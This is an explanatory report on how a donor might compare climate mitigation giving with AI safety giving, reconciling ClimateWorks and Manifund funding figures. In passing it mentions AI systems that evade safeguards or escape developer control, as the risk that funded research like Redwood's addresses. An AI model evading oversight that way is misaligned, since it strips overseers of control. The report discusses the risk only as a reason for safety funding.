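# Climate Philanthropy and AI Safety Philanthropy: How a Donor Can Compare Them

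## The donor's question and the ideas it needs

A donor has $1 million to give and must choose between a climate charity and an AI safety organisation. The climate charity works on mitigation, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing carbon dioxide from the air. Adaptation, which helps people cope with a warmer climate, is a separate purpose. The AI safety organisation works to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as a system that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that its developers can no longer control.

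The argument from neglectedness favors giving to AI safety, because climate receives many times more charitable money. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026), the latest report from a foundation that tracks the field, puts giving by foundations and individuals for climate mitigation at between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024. For AI safety, the entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a grantmaking platform's running list of funders, add up to roughly $0.6 billion for 2025 and about $1.9 billion expected for 2026. Donors tend to take the best opportunities first, so a field with little money should still have good ones open, and the next dollar for AI safety should do more than the next dollar for climate.

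Funders also cite the gap with climate. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists it among the reasons for new donors to enter the field. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures. It wrote the article to recruit donors, so a donor should check the argument before acting on it, though that purpose does not make the argument wrong.

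### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Many philanthropists never compare causes at all and stay with problems near or dear to them, as an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review observes. For those who do compare, Coefficient Giving devised a framework, and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with social impact, gave it a quantitative form. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good that an extra dollar does into three factors:

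- Scale is the good done per share of the problem solved.
- Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar.

When a donor multiplies the three factors, the middle terms cancel, leaving good done per dollar, which is the marginal value of a gift. The table shows this calculation for a $1 million gift, using invented figures and arbitrary units of good.

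| | Yearly funding | Increase from $1 million | Share solved per 1% more money | Good per 1% solved | Good done by the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause A | $2 billion | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5 |
| Cause B, as tractable as A | $100 million | 1% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cause B, 40 times less tractable | $100 million | 1% | 0.0025% | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| Cause B, 40 times less tractable, 5 times the scale | $100 million | 1% | 0.0025% | 5,000 | 12.5 |

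Cause B has a twentieth of cause A's funding, and in the second row a gift to B does twenty times as much good. This is the case that the argument from neglectedness describes, where the causes differ only in funding. If B is also 40 times harder to make progress on, A becomes the better choice by two to one, and giving B a larger scale then puts B ahead again. The figures also assume that a given percentage increase in funding solves the same share of a problem at any budget. Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, expects this pattern, known as logarithmic returns, to hold approximately in many cases.

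A fortyfold difference in tractability is plausible. The essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues for the range in its title, which is five times what is needed to cancel a twentyfold funding gap.

A shortage of money isn't always a good sign either. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which accounts for almost two thirds of ill health worldwide. Very few institutes study how to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. Low funding suggests an opportunity when others have stayed away for bad reasons, such as placing little value on future generations. So the donor has to ask why AI safety has had so little money. The reason may be that the field is young and its benefits fall largely to people not yet born, or that well-informed funders looked and found little worth funding.

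"Neglectedness" is used in three ways. Coefficient Giving looks for causes that get little attention from others, "particularly other major philanthropists", whereas 80,000 Hours bases its score on all direct spending on a problem, whoever pays. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* defines neglectedness as the good that one more person working on the problem would do. That definition makes a neglected cause a good use of money automatically, so citing neglectedness as a reason to fund it proves nothing. It is safer to use "neglectedness" for the amount of resources a problem receives and "marginal value" for the good that the next dollar does.

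The method is also imprecise. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten, and it is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two problems' total scores differ by at least four points, or a hundredfold. It considers a difference of three points, or about thirtyfold, to be close. The headline funding totals for climate and AI safety differ by less than a hundredfold, so funding alone would not settle the donor's question by 80,000 Hours' own standard.

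### Average and marginal value

80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) calls the phrase "on the margin" crucial because the aim is to do more good given how the rest of society already spends its resources. The average value of a cause is all the good done so far divided by all the money spent, while its marginal value is the good the next dollar adds.

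The average value of past donations and the value of the next one can differ greatly. Mass immunisation of children is among the most effective things anyone has done for global health, so its average value is very high, but governments and several large foundations already pay for it, and a new donor may find little left to fund. Or suppose a climate charity has spent $50 million and prevented 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, an average of $1 a tonne, mostly through one early campaign for a new law. Its next project would cost $1 million and prevent 200,000 tonnes, or $5 a tonne. A donor who relied on the charity's average would overestimate the effect of a gift fivefold.

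Cotton-Barratt (2016) explained such diminishing returns with the metaphor of prospecting for gold. Some problems do not have diminishing returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives the example of a pile of rubbish in a back garden, where each payment to a haulier removes about as much as the last. For a problem like this, it hardly matters how much others have already spent.

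Marginal value also depends on who is giving. Coefficient Giving says it can typically point outside donors to AI safety grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants Good Ventures makes in the field. Some of these grants fall outside what Good Ventures will fund, and some policy groups gain influence from having a wider range of backers. These reasons are plausible, but the multiplier is Coefficient Giving's own estimate, and the article gives no calculation for it.

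### Counterfactual impact

A gift's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Success stories rarely separate the two. The Drive Electric Campaign, a coalition of more than 240 organisations, aimed for zero-emission models to average 15% of car sales across China, the United States, Europe and India. *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024), an earlier edition of the ClimateWorks count, reports that sales passed the target in 2022, four years ahead of schedule. But carmakers and governments were also working to increase these sales, so the campaign's donors can claim credit only for growth that would not have happened without their gifts.

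The case is stronger when another funder has just left. Breakthrough Energy, the climate organisation that Bill Gates founded, closed its climate programme in March 2025. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give money away, then supplied $3.5 million as the main funding to launch the Innovation Initiative, a project on innovation policy, according to press coverage reproduced in Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025). Without this grant, the project might well have started later or not at all. But if another foundation was ready to step in, the grant achieved much less than its size suggests.

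In AI safety, the effect of a gift can depend on how Good Ventures responds. If Good Ventures would have covered the organisation's whole budget anyway, the donor's $1 million frees $1 million of Good Ventures' money, and the gift's effect is whatever Good Ventures does with that money. The gift can also bring in money. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want less than half of their funding to come from any single source, so $1 from someone else can lead Good Ventures to give about $1 more. The organisation might then end up with $2 million. The donor can claim only the improvement, if there is one, from moving the second million, since Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it on something else, quite possibly also in AI safety.

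### Commitments and payments

A commitment is the total a funder promises in a grant, and a payment is the part it hands over in a given year. Esmaeili and colleagues count payments wherever they can, so a $50 million gift that runs for ten years enters their data as $5 million a year. They include a large pledge only once money begins to reach the field. When they don't know how long a grant lasts, they assume one year and record the full amount at once.

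Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports the organization's yearly AI safety totals as commitments. Two grants show how much this can differ from counting yearly payments. Staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that develops safeguards meant to hold even when an AI system tries to evade them, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Together the grants come to at least $138 million if counted as commitments in a single year, but about $58 million a year if paid in equal yearly installments.

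When a field is growing fast and its funders are signing many long grants, commitments are much larger than payments. A donor who compares AI safety commitments with climate payments will therefore underestimate the funding gap between the two fields.

### What each kind of giving buys

Climate donors mostly try to influence decisions about much larger public and private sums, rather than pay for the energy transition themselves. The purposes that Esmaeili and colleagues list include helping countries carry out their Paris Agreement pledges, informal diplomacy, litigation, public campaigns, and advocacy on financial regulation. Clean electricity receives more foundation money than any other sector, according to *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026), and even there the work includes reforming how utilities operate. Other grants fund analysis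 and early-stage innovation. The Global Methane Hub, which more than 20 philanthropies set up in 2021, has supported tools that help officials enforce methane rules, including a system that alerts governments and companies to major leaks.

AI safety money goes largely to people and, increasingly, to the computing power they need for experiments. Some of it pays for technical research like Redwood's. Some pays for evaluation. Coefficient Giving, for example, funded Percy Liang at Stanford University to create Cybench, a set of tests that developers and government institutes use to check a model's hacking ability before its release. In policy, it has funded the think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security to study controls on AI chips and ways to prevent the theft of trained models. Training researchers is the other large item. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with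 experienced mentors, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. The figure is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many would have entered the field without the programme.

The donor's $1 million would cover less than a third of the Founders Pledge grant to the Innovation Initiative. In AI safety, it could help five to fifty people change careers, if each received the $20,000 to $200,000 that Manifund says the training organisation BlueDot Impact generally offers.

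### The order of the steps

Neither the tonnes of carbon dioxide nor the reduction in AI risk appears on the receipt, so the donor has to estimate both. A sound comparison gets there in roughly this order:

1. Count the giving on each side, and write down what each count includes.
2. Put both counts on one basis, with matching years and with payments set against payments.
3. Find out what else pays for the work. Governments and companies spend heavily on clean energy, and AI companies employ safety researchers of their own.
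4. Look inside the totals, at how many donors supply the money and which parts of each cause go short. The parts should be about equally broad, because a well-chosen narrow problem nearly always looks better than a wide one.
5. Correct for diminishing returns, and for money that is likely to arrive soon whatever the donor does.
6. Estimate what specific organisations would do with the next $1 million, then convert the results into a common unit. This is the hardest step, since the donor has to weigh a tonne of carbon dioxide against a small change in the probability of a catastrophe.

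## Counting climate giving

Almost every published total for climate giving comes from ClimateWorks. Newspapers and trade outlets repeat its numbers, so agreement among them doesn't confirm the count. ClimateWorks also makes grants and urges donors to give more. Beasley (2023), in *Climate philanthropy report shows disappointing lack of funding*, names the Bezos Earth Fund, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation and Open Philanthropy among ClimateWorks's backers. It is hard to say which way these interests would push the figures, since ClimateWorks could use a high total as evidence of momentum or a low one as evidence of need. The bigger problem is that the total combines a count of foundation grants with a much rougher estimate of what individuals give.

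### Foundation grants

The fullest account of the method is in the annex to the December 2024 edition, which covers 2019 to 2023. Esmaeili and colleagues start with data from more than 90 foundations that have large climate programmes. They add data on other foundations from websites, tax filings and three organisations that collect grant data: Candid in the United States, the European association Philea, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

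Esmaeili and colleagues then try to remove money that has been counted twice. Foundations often give to each other. According to the Packard Foundation's page on its grants to ClimateWorks, *ClimateWorks Foundation*, Packard gave ClimateWorks $10 million for general support in 2025, and ClimateWorks has passed on more than $1.7 billion to over 750 grantees since 2008. Counting both Packard's gift and the grants that ClimateWorks made with it would count the same dollars twice. Esmaeili and colleagues write that they take "significant measures" against this but don't describe them.

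Because the count records yearly payments rather than commitments, it is much lower than a sum of announcements. For example, the $1 billion for climate over five years that the Rockefeller Foundation announced in 2023 adds $200 million a year if the foundation pays in equal instalments. However, the count includes grants of unknown length in full in their first year. Packard's $14 million grant to ClimateWorks for the Climate and Land Use Alliance runs for 24 months, so it should add $7 million a year, but without the end date it would add $14 million to 2025. While funding is growing, such errors make each year's total somewhat too high.

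Missing funders, by contrast, make the total too low. Esmaeili and colleagues estimate that foundations' climate giving in 2023 was "at least" $4.8 billion, presumably because some foundations neither share their data nor publish enough for their giving to be counted.

"Mitigation" is a broad category that includes public campaigns, sustainable lifestyles, and air quality and health work linked to emissions. Esmaeili and colleagues also describe a growing number of funders who approach climate through another cause, such as public health. Part of the growth since 2019 may therefore be money that foundations would once have labelled differently. Broad categories can also mislead in other ways. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Climate Giving Flatlined in 2022, but Foundation Giving Rose Slightly* (2023), Spencer Ozer of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy objects that ClimateWorks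 put climate justice in a mixed category with 19% of climate funding in the United States and Canada, while the justice groups he studied received about 1%.

### Individual donations

Nobody can add up individual gifts in the same way, because tax reporting differs between countries and many countries publish little data. ClimateWorks instead uses market-sizing research by two firms, Barton Consulting and Wealth-X. Such research usually starts from a broad total, in this case all giving by individuals, and estimates the share that goes to one purpose.

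For 2023, the firms' midpoint estimate was roughly $10.5 billion, excluding large gifts, which they estimated separately at $215 million to $1.9 billion. After what it calls "additional validation", ClimateWorks published a range of $5 billion to $11 billion, including large gifts.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. The firms' midpoint is close to the top of the published range, which has a midpoint of $8 billion. Adding the large gifts to the firms' midpoint gives $10.7 billion to $12.4 billion, mostly above the published range. ClimateWorks evidently thought the firms' figure was more likely too high than too low, but the annex doesn't explain why. If the firms were right, climate giving from all sources in 2023 was between $15.5 billion and $17.2 billion, and the published maximum of $15.8 billion is too low.

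A rough check supports ClimateWorks' caution. The firms estimate that individuals gave $567 billion to all causes in 2023, so the published range implies that climate received between 0.9% and 1.9% of that. Esmaeili and colleagues estimate that foundations and individuals together gave $885 billion. If the two totals were calculated on the same basis, foundations gave about $318 billion, of which climate received 1.5%. Individuals give heavily to churches, schools and hospitals, so climate probably receives a smaller share of their giving than of giving by foundations with professional staff. This is only weak evidence for the lower half of the range, because an error of one percentage point in the assumed share would move the estimate by $5.7 billion, nearly the width of the range.

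The estimate for individual gifts of $50,000 or more is even less precise. The range for 2022 was $200 million to $1.5 billion, down from $500 million to $2 billion the year before. Helen Mountford, who heads ClimateWorks, couldn't tell The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether such gifts had actually fallen. In the same article, the Climate Leadership Initiative, which advises wealthy donors, said it had helped 77 families give $4.1 billion over four years, or about $1 billion a year. That fits within both ranges, but it is only a partial check because some of these families probably give through foundations, and their money would then belong in the foundation half of the count.

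### The totals from 2019 to 2024

The table shows the foundation series alongside the totals ClimateWorks first published for each year. The early totals come from press reports: The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations and Big Donors Gave at Least $5 Billion Worldwide* (2020) for 2019, Devex's *Climate change philanthropy is rising but not quickly enough* for 2020, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charitable Giving to Fight Climate Change Now Tops at Least $7.5 Billion* (2022) for 2021. Beasley gives both the climate total and world giving for 2022. The shares are calculated from the two columns before them, except for 2024, which uses the share ClimateWorks published because its summary of the findings gives no world total.

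| Year | Foundations | Foundations and individuals | World giving to all causes | Climate's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.7 billion | $5–9 billion | | |
| 2020 | $2.3 billion | $6–10 billion | $750 billion | 0.8–1.3% |
| 2021 | $3.4 billion | at least $7.5 billion | | |
| 2022 | $4.2 billion | $7.8–12.8 billion | $811 billion | 1.0–1.6% |
| 2023 | $4.8 billion | $9.3–15.8 billion | $885 billion | 1.1–1.8% |
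| 2024 | about $6 billion | $11.7–18.4 billion | | "about 2.1%" |

The $6 billion figure for 2024 comes from Menon and Dooley, who call it funding for climate change mitigation without saying that it covers only foundations. Readers could easily mistake it for all climate giving. It must be the foundation figure, because they also describe it as more than double the 2020 total and 30% above 2023, and only the foundation series fits both comparisons.

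People who compare climate with other causes often quote "$10–16 billion a year". That is in effect the 2023 figure, since $4.8 billion from foundations plus $5–11 billion from individuals comes to $9.8–15.8 billion. It stayed in use because ClimateWorks, which published the 2023 count in December 2024, did not publish the 2024 count until 2026. Both ends of the 2024 range are about 15% higher.

Subtracting the $6 billion given by foundations from the 2024 total leaves roughly $5.7 billion to $12.4 billion from individuals. Foundation giving, which is measured, is about half of the total at the low end and a third at the high end. The rest is estimated with a model. The range for individuals is $6.7 billion wide, close to the $6.5 billion for 2023, which suggests that ClimateWorks estimated individual giving in much the same way in both years. Between 2023 and 2024, the total rose by $2.4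 billion at the low end and $2.6 billion at the high end, but foundation giving rose by only about $1.2 billion, so about half of the growth also comes from the model.

### Testing the published figures

ClimateWorks writes that the 2024 range "represents about 2.1%" of philanthropic giving worldwide and passes 2% for the first time. The 2.1% appears to refer to the top of the range. If so, world giving in 2024 was about $876 billion, which is 1% below the 2023 total of $885 billion, a difference within rounding. If the 2.1% referred to the middle of the range, world giving would have been about $717 billion, a fall of 19% in one year. If it referred to the bottom, world giving would have been about $557 billion, a fall of 37%.

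The 2.1% is therefore almost certainly the upper limit. With world giving at $876 billion, climate's share was about 1.3% at the low end and 1.7% in the middle. It passed 2% only if individual giving was near the highest value that ClimateWorks considers plausible. The published data for 2022 gave a range of 1% to 1.6%, which is better than giving a single figure. The low end has risen too, so the upward trend is real either way.

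A 30% rise in foundation giving to $6 billion implies that foundations gave $4.6 billion in 2023, but the published figure is $4.8 billion. ClimateWorks revises its figures every year and may have lowered the one for 2023, but rounding is enough to explain the gap. A 30% rise from $4.8 billion gives $6.24 billion, which someone writing for a general audience would round to $6 billion. The clean electricity figures also suggest that the total was rounded down. Menon and Dooley report that clean electricity received $840 million, or 13% of sector-focused giving, which implies that sector-focused giving was between $6.2 billion and $6.7 billion.

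The clean electricity check is only modest evidence, because "sector-focused giving" may leave out some grants and ClimateWorks' percentages don't always match its sums. For example, the 2024 edition lists clean electricity as 10% of foundation funding over five years, but $1.83 billion is 11% of the $16.4 billion total. Still, about $6.2 billion is consistent with everything published and is probably the more accurate figure for 2024. Using it would lower the estimate for individuals to between $5.5 billion and $12.2 billion.

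Revisions can matter more than this. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in November 2023 that foundation giving had grown by 12% in 2022, after 45% in 2021, and Mountford called the picture "fairly disappointing". The series published a year later put growth in 2022 at 24%, from $3.4 billion to $4.2 billion, which removed much of the slowdown that had worried climate funders. Not all revisions are this large. The 2019 figure was $1.68 billion when first published and $1.7 billion in the later series. But the 30% for 2024 is a first estimate, like the 12%, so it is a poor basis for a donor's forecast.

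Errors also arise when others repeat the figures. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Climate Giving Grew by 20% Last Year* (2024) states that clean electricity received $1.83 billion from foundations in 2023. That amount is the total for 2019 to 2023, an average of about $370 million a year. If the article were right, clean electricity would have received 38% of all foundation climate giving in 2023.

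### What the count leaves out

Adaptation is the largest charitable purpose outside the count, and ClimateWorks tracks it separately. A first survey of more than 40 foundations found at least $600 million in adaptation giving in 2023, and ClimateWorks expected $650 million to $700 million for 2024. Holder's *Global philanthropic funding for climate adaptation more than doubles to $870m* reports that the 2024 total was a record $870 million. AgFunderNews' *‘Philanthropy can’t do it alone’ says Gates Foundation* puts the growth from 2021 to 2024 at 120%, which implies about $400 million in 2021.

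The increase from $600 million to $870 million probably overstates one year's growth. ClimateWorks (2025) describes the first report as a qualitative baseline survey and the later one as an analysis of more detailed data from 40 foundations, so some of the increase may come from better records. Adding $870 million to the mitigation figure would raise the estimate of foundation giving for climate in 2024 by about 14%, but it might count some grants twice, because a project such as restoring a mangrove forest can both store carbon and protect a coast from storms.

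The count excludes investments because they aren't gifts. If a billionaire puts $100 million into a battery company and hopes for a return, the money isn't counted, even though it may cut more emissions than a grant of the same size. Clean energy shares in a foundation's endowment are also excluded. Grants that help build a market for such investments do count, under sustainable finance.

The count also excludes donations to candidates and parties, which aren't charitable gifts even when the donor's only motive is climate policy. It does include foundation grants for advocacy and public campaigns, so it covers part of what donors spend to influence climate policy.

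Counts of climate giving deliberately exclude governments and companies, which supply nearly all climate finance. Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance Snapshot 2026* (2026) puts climate finance from all sources above $2 trillion in 2024.

### Early signs for 2025

ClimateWorks has no total for 2025 yet. Menon and Dooley conclude from surveys and interviews that climate funding "held firm or continued to increase" that year. This evidence is weak because funders who have left the field are less likely to answer a survey about it, and interviews don't measure how much money funders gave. Foundations also pay many grants over several years, so a decision in 2025 to cut back may not reduce payments until 2026 or 2027.

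Until the 2025 data arrive, a donor can reasonably use the 2024 figures unchanged, labeled as 2024. Applying another 30% rise would put foundation giving at about $8 billion for 2025, but nobody has evidence for that number.

### Which figure to use

The foundation figure, about $6 billion in 2024, is the best match for a count of named AI safety funders. It is based mostly on records of actual grants and counts payments by year. It leaves out people who give directly, so the AI safety count should leave them out too, or the donor should state the mismatch.

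The full range of $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion is an estimate of charitable giving of any kind to climate mitigation. It should stay a range, because nothing in the published method supports the midpoint of about $15 billion as a best estimate, and in 2023 the firms' own central figure for individuals was far above the middle of ClimateWorks' range. The uncertainty is tolerable for comparing causes, since the top of the range is only 1.6 times the bottom.

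The foundation series from a single edition is the safest measure of growth over time. The totals in the table come from different editions, so a change between two of them could reflect either a new estimate or new money. A donor who wants to know climate's share of world philanthropy should use 1.3% to 2.1% for 2024. Adaptation, at $870 million, belongs in the comparison only if the donor would consider funding it, and should be listed separately.

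## Counting AI safety giving

No organisation surveys AI safety donors the way ClimateWorks surveys climate foundations, so anyone who wants a total has to add it up funder by funder. The best starting point is the list that Manifund keeps for people seeking grants. Its 1 November 2026 edition gives figures for thirteen funders. Manifund took these figures from grant databases, job postings, blog posts and private messages, and many are best guesses.

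| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target on a deleted hiring page |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million | Plan in a job posting |
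| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million | Private messages |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11 million | Ten months of grants, extrapolated |
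| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10 million | €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Ten months of donations, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | Its predecessor's remaining money |
| **Sum of the rows** | **$566 million** | **$1.85 billion** | |

### Overlaps and gaps between the rows

Several of these organisations direct other people's money. Longview advises wealthy donors, and Astralis pools gifts from more than a dozen of them. SFF's part-time evaluators recommend how to spend money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and, since 2026, from Dustin Moskovitz. Lightcone Commons opened in 2026 with a similar process and some of the same funders.

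The same dollar can therefore appear in two rows, and adding the rows counts it twice. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund. About $2 million of the money in the Transformative AI Fund's row is going out through Lightcone Commons. BlueDot makes grants from money it has raised, including $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving. Even if Coefficient Giving supplied everything BlueDot gives away in 2026, these overlaps would total about $16 million, less than 1% of all the giving counted. Moskovitz is also funding $29 million of SFF's main round and roughly $5 million of Lightcone's first round. If Coefficient Giving's $1 billion includes those sums, the double counting would total about $50 million, or 3%.

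Regranting causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Manifund gives budgets to individual experts, who choose the grants. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* puts their 2025 grants at $2.0 million. A count should include either the donor's gift to the budget or the expert's grant from it, but not both.

The rows also differ in reliability. SFF's is among the most reliable because SFF publishes its recommendations, though only about $29 million of its $34.3 million for 2025 went to AI work. Longview's is much less reliable. Longview Philanthropy said in a fundraising post that it had directed over $50 million in 2025, a team member later said over $60 million, and Longview gave a figure of over $75 million in an August 2026 job posting. That last figure covers all of Longview's giving, including grants for work on nuclear weapons. Outsiders can't use grant records to resolve the discrepancy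 because Longview sends reports on its private funds only to donors. Its public fund received just $1.5 million in 2025, from 2,171 people.

Other funders are missing altogether. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made $7.1 million in grants in 2025 but has no row. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants worth over $1 million, mostly for testing AI models and coordinating policy groups. Some gifts come from foundations that few people associate with AI. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for meetings of scientists on AI risk, under the headings "Special Initiatives" and "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". Gifts like these are easy to overlook, but it would take hundreds to change the total much.

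Manifund also runs Trace, a database of individual grants. *Announcing Trace* reported $2.8 billion in recorded AI safety funding when the database opened in August 2026, and the total had reached $3.5 billion by November. Trace draws largely on the same records as the list of funders, so it isn't an independent check. Manifund warns that AI assigns most of the cause labels and that the database includes guesses for funders that don't report. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace has individual records for only 9% of an estimated $47 million.

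### Coefficient Giving's figures

An error in Coefficient Giving's row matters more than errors in most of the other rows combined. Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and being on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

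Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published in March, warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could absorb more money later. The letter also says that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025. Unlike the AI forecast for 2026, that figure covers every cause it funds, including global health and farm animal welfare, and AI safety was about a third of it. Technical AI safety alone received $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025.

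Manifund calculated the $409 million in the table from Coefficient Giving's public grants database, adding $324.3 million in 2025 grants from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund to $85.0 million from the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. The total is too broad in one respect, because the Opportunities Fund also pays for effective altruism groups, academic research and career development with no particular link to AI, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that describes these grants.

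The database is also incomplete. The chief executive's letter mentions more than 200 grants for technical AI safety in 2025, but the database lists only 189 grants of any kind under the Navigating Transformative AI Fund for that year. Entries also change after publication. The Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million within two weeks in the autumn of 2026, apparently because staff changed the dates or categories of some grants.

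Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million is about $27 million more than the total shown for the AI fund. Unpublished grants or field-building grants from the Opportunities Fund could explain the difference. Coefficient Giving also funds AI policy, which its description of the $351 million doesn't mention, so the full figure may be higher. For a donor who wants a single number, $351 million is the better choice because the organisation knows about grants it hasn't published. Using it lowers the 2025 total to $508 million.

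The database is too far behind to use for 2026. It lacks a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, as well as the Redwood Research grant of more than $70 million and $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Together these are worth about as much as the $240.6 million the AI fund has listed for 2026 so far.

### The years before 2025

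For earlier years, the usual source is *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post by Stephen McAleese on the forum LessWrong, updated in January 2025. The post includes older estimates that put spending at about $9 million in 2017 and $40 million in 2019. McAleese's own figure for 2024 is $111.2 million, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and $13.2 million from SFF.

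Much of the apparent fivefold growth in giving, from $111 million in 2024 to $566 million in 2025, comes from the change of method. Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2024 is 2.6 times what McAleese found for the same funder, and using it raises the 2024 total to about $216 million. McAleese counted only research on risks from advanced AI, and he worked from the public database soon after the year ended. He also has no separate entries for Longview, Macroscopic or the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. SFF's own chart shows $41 million for 2024 across all its causes, which could add as much as $28 million to the total.

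Coefficient Giving's series is the most reliable measure of growth because one organisation compiled all of it. It shows giving doubling in 2025 and nearly tripling in 2026.

McAleese's total also includes money from outside philanthropy: $10 million from the US government's National Science Foundation, $9.9 million from an OpenAI grant programme and $3 million from a fund that AI companies set up. Without these, his total is $88 million. A commenter on the post had projected $189 million for the same year, partly by including a British government taskforce and AI companies' safety teams. The commenter also guessed that the Future of Life Institute would give $30 million, whereas McAleese later estimated $5 million.

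The Future of Life Institute is another example of why a count should track grants to the people doing the work. In 2021 it received cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. Counting the whole gift that year would have made 2021 look like a record year for AI safety, even though the institute has spent only a small part of it each year since.

### Biosecurity, resilience and present harms

Coefficient Giving reports biosecurity separately from AI. It gave $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first eight months or so of 2026. It makes more sense to count only the grants that deal with AI's part in the danger, such as tests of whether a model can help design a biological weapon. There is a case for including all the money, since one of the main fears about advanced AI is that it will help someone make such a weapon. But the programme's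 priorities include better respirators, safer buildings, systems that detect any pathogen and faster medical countermeasures, all of which would be as useful against a pathogen made without AI. Including the whole programme would add about 11% to the 2025 total and 8% to the 2026 total.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants are harder to classify. The foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and its "AI resilience" programme covers biological threats, cyber threats, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Work on model safety belongs in the count, and some of the work on cyber threats probably does, but the work on young people mostly concerns existing harms. In June 2026 the foundation said that it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for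 the foundation is based partly on that statement and partly on the foundation's plan to invest over $1 billion across all its programmes within a year. The foundation counts grant agreements towards that plan when it approves them, which may be long before it pays. Until the list is published, a donor should quote the 2026 total both with the foundation's grants ($1.85 billion) and without them ($1.60 billion).

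An even larger sum depends on whether work on present harms counts as AI safety. Ten foundations launched a coalition called Humanity AI in October 2025 with $500 million to spend over five years, according to *Top 20 Foundations Funding AI Research (Ranked by Giving)* (Klein, 2026), an article on a grant-search company's blog. The MacArthur Foundation co-chairs the coalition. Manifund has no row for it. Grants for work on jobs, privacy, fairness or disinformation would fall outside McAleese's definition of AI safety and any count limited to severe harm from advanced AI, but grants for work on catastrophic misuse would qualify.

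Counting the whole pledge as a 2025 commitment would nearly double that year's total, to $1.07 billion. Spreading it evenly would add $100 million a year. A narrow count should leave it out until the coalition's grants show how much goes to preventing severe harm. But ClimateWorks defines mitigation broadly, so a donor could reasonably compare its climate total with a similarly broad AI figure, as long as that figure is labeled as broad.

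### Compute, investments and politics

In October 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, promised computing power for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. It valued the gift at $250 million over five years. Manifund leaves the gift out of its table, and a count of giving by foundations and individuals should do the same because Nvidia is a company. The $250 million is also Nvidia's own valuation, and a laboratory can't pay salaries with donated computing time. Cash grants that researchers spend on computing power do count, and Coefficient Giving has been encouraging its grantees to ask for more of them.

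Investments need a separate line because ClimateWorks excludes them from climate giving, and including them for AI safety would make the two counts inconsistent. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have begun investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and by default they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to that charity, Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. The money helps a safety company grow, but any profit will pay for malaria nets. If one person counts the investment as AI safety giving and another counts the shares as a gift to global health, the same money is counted twice.

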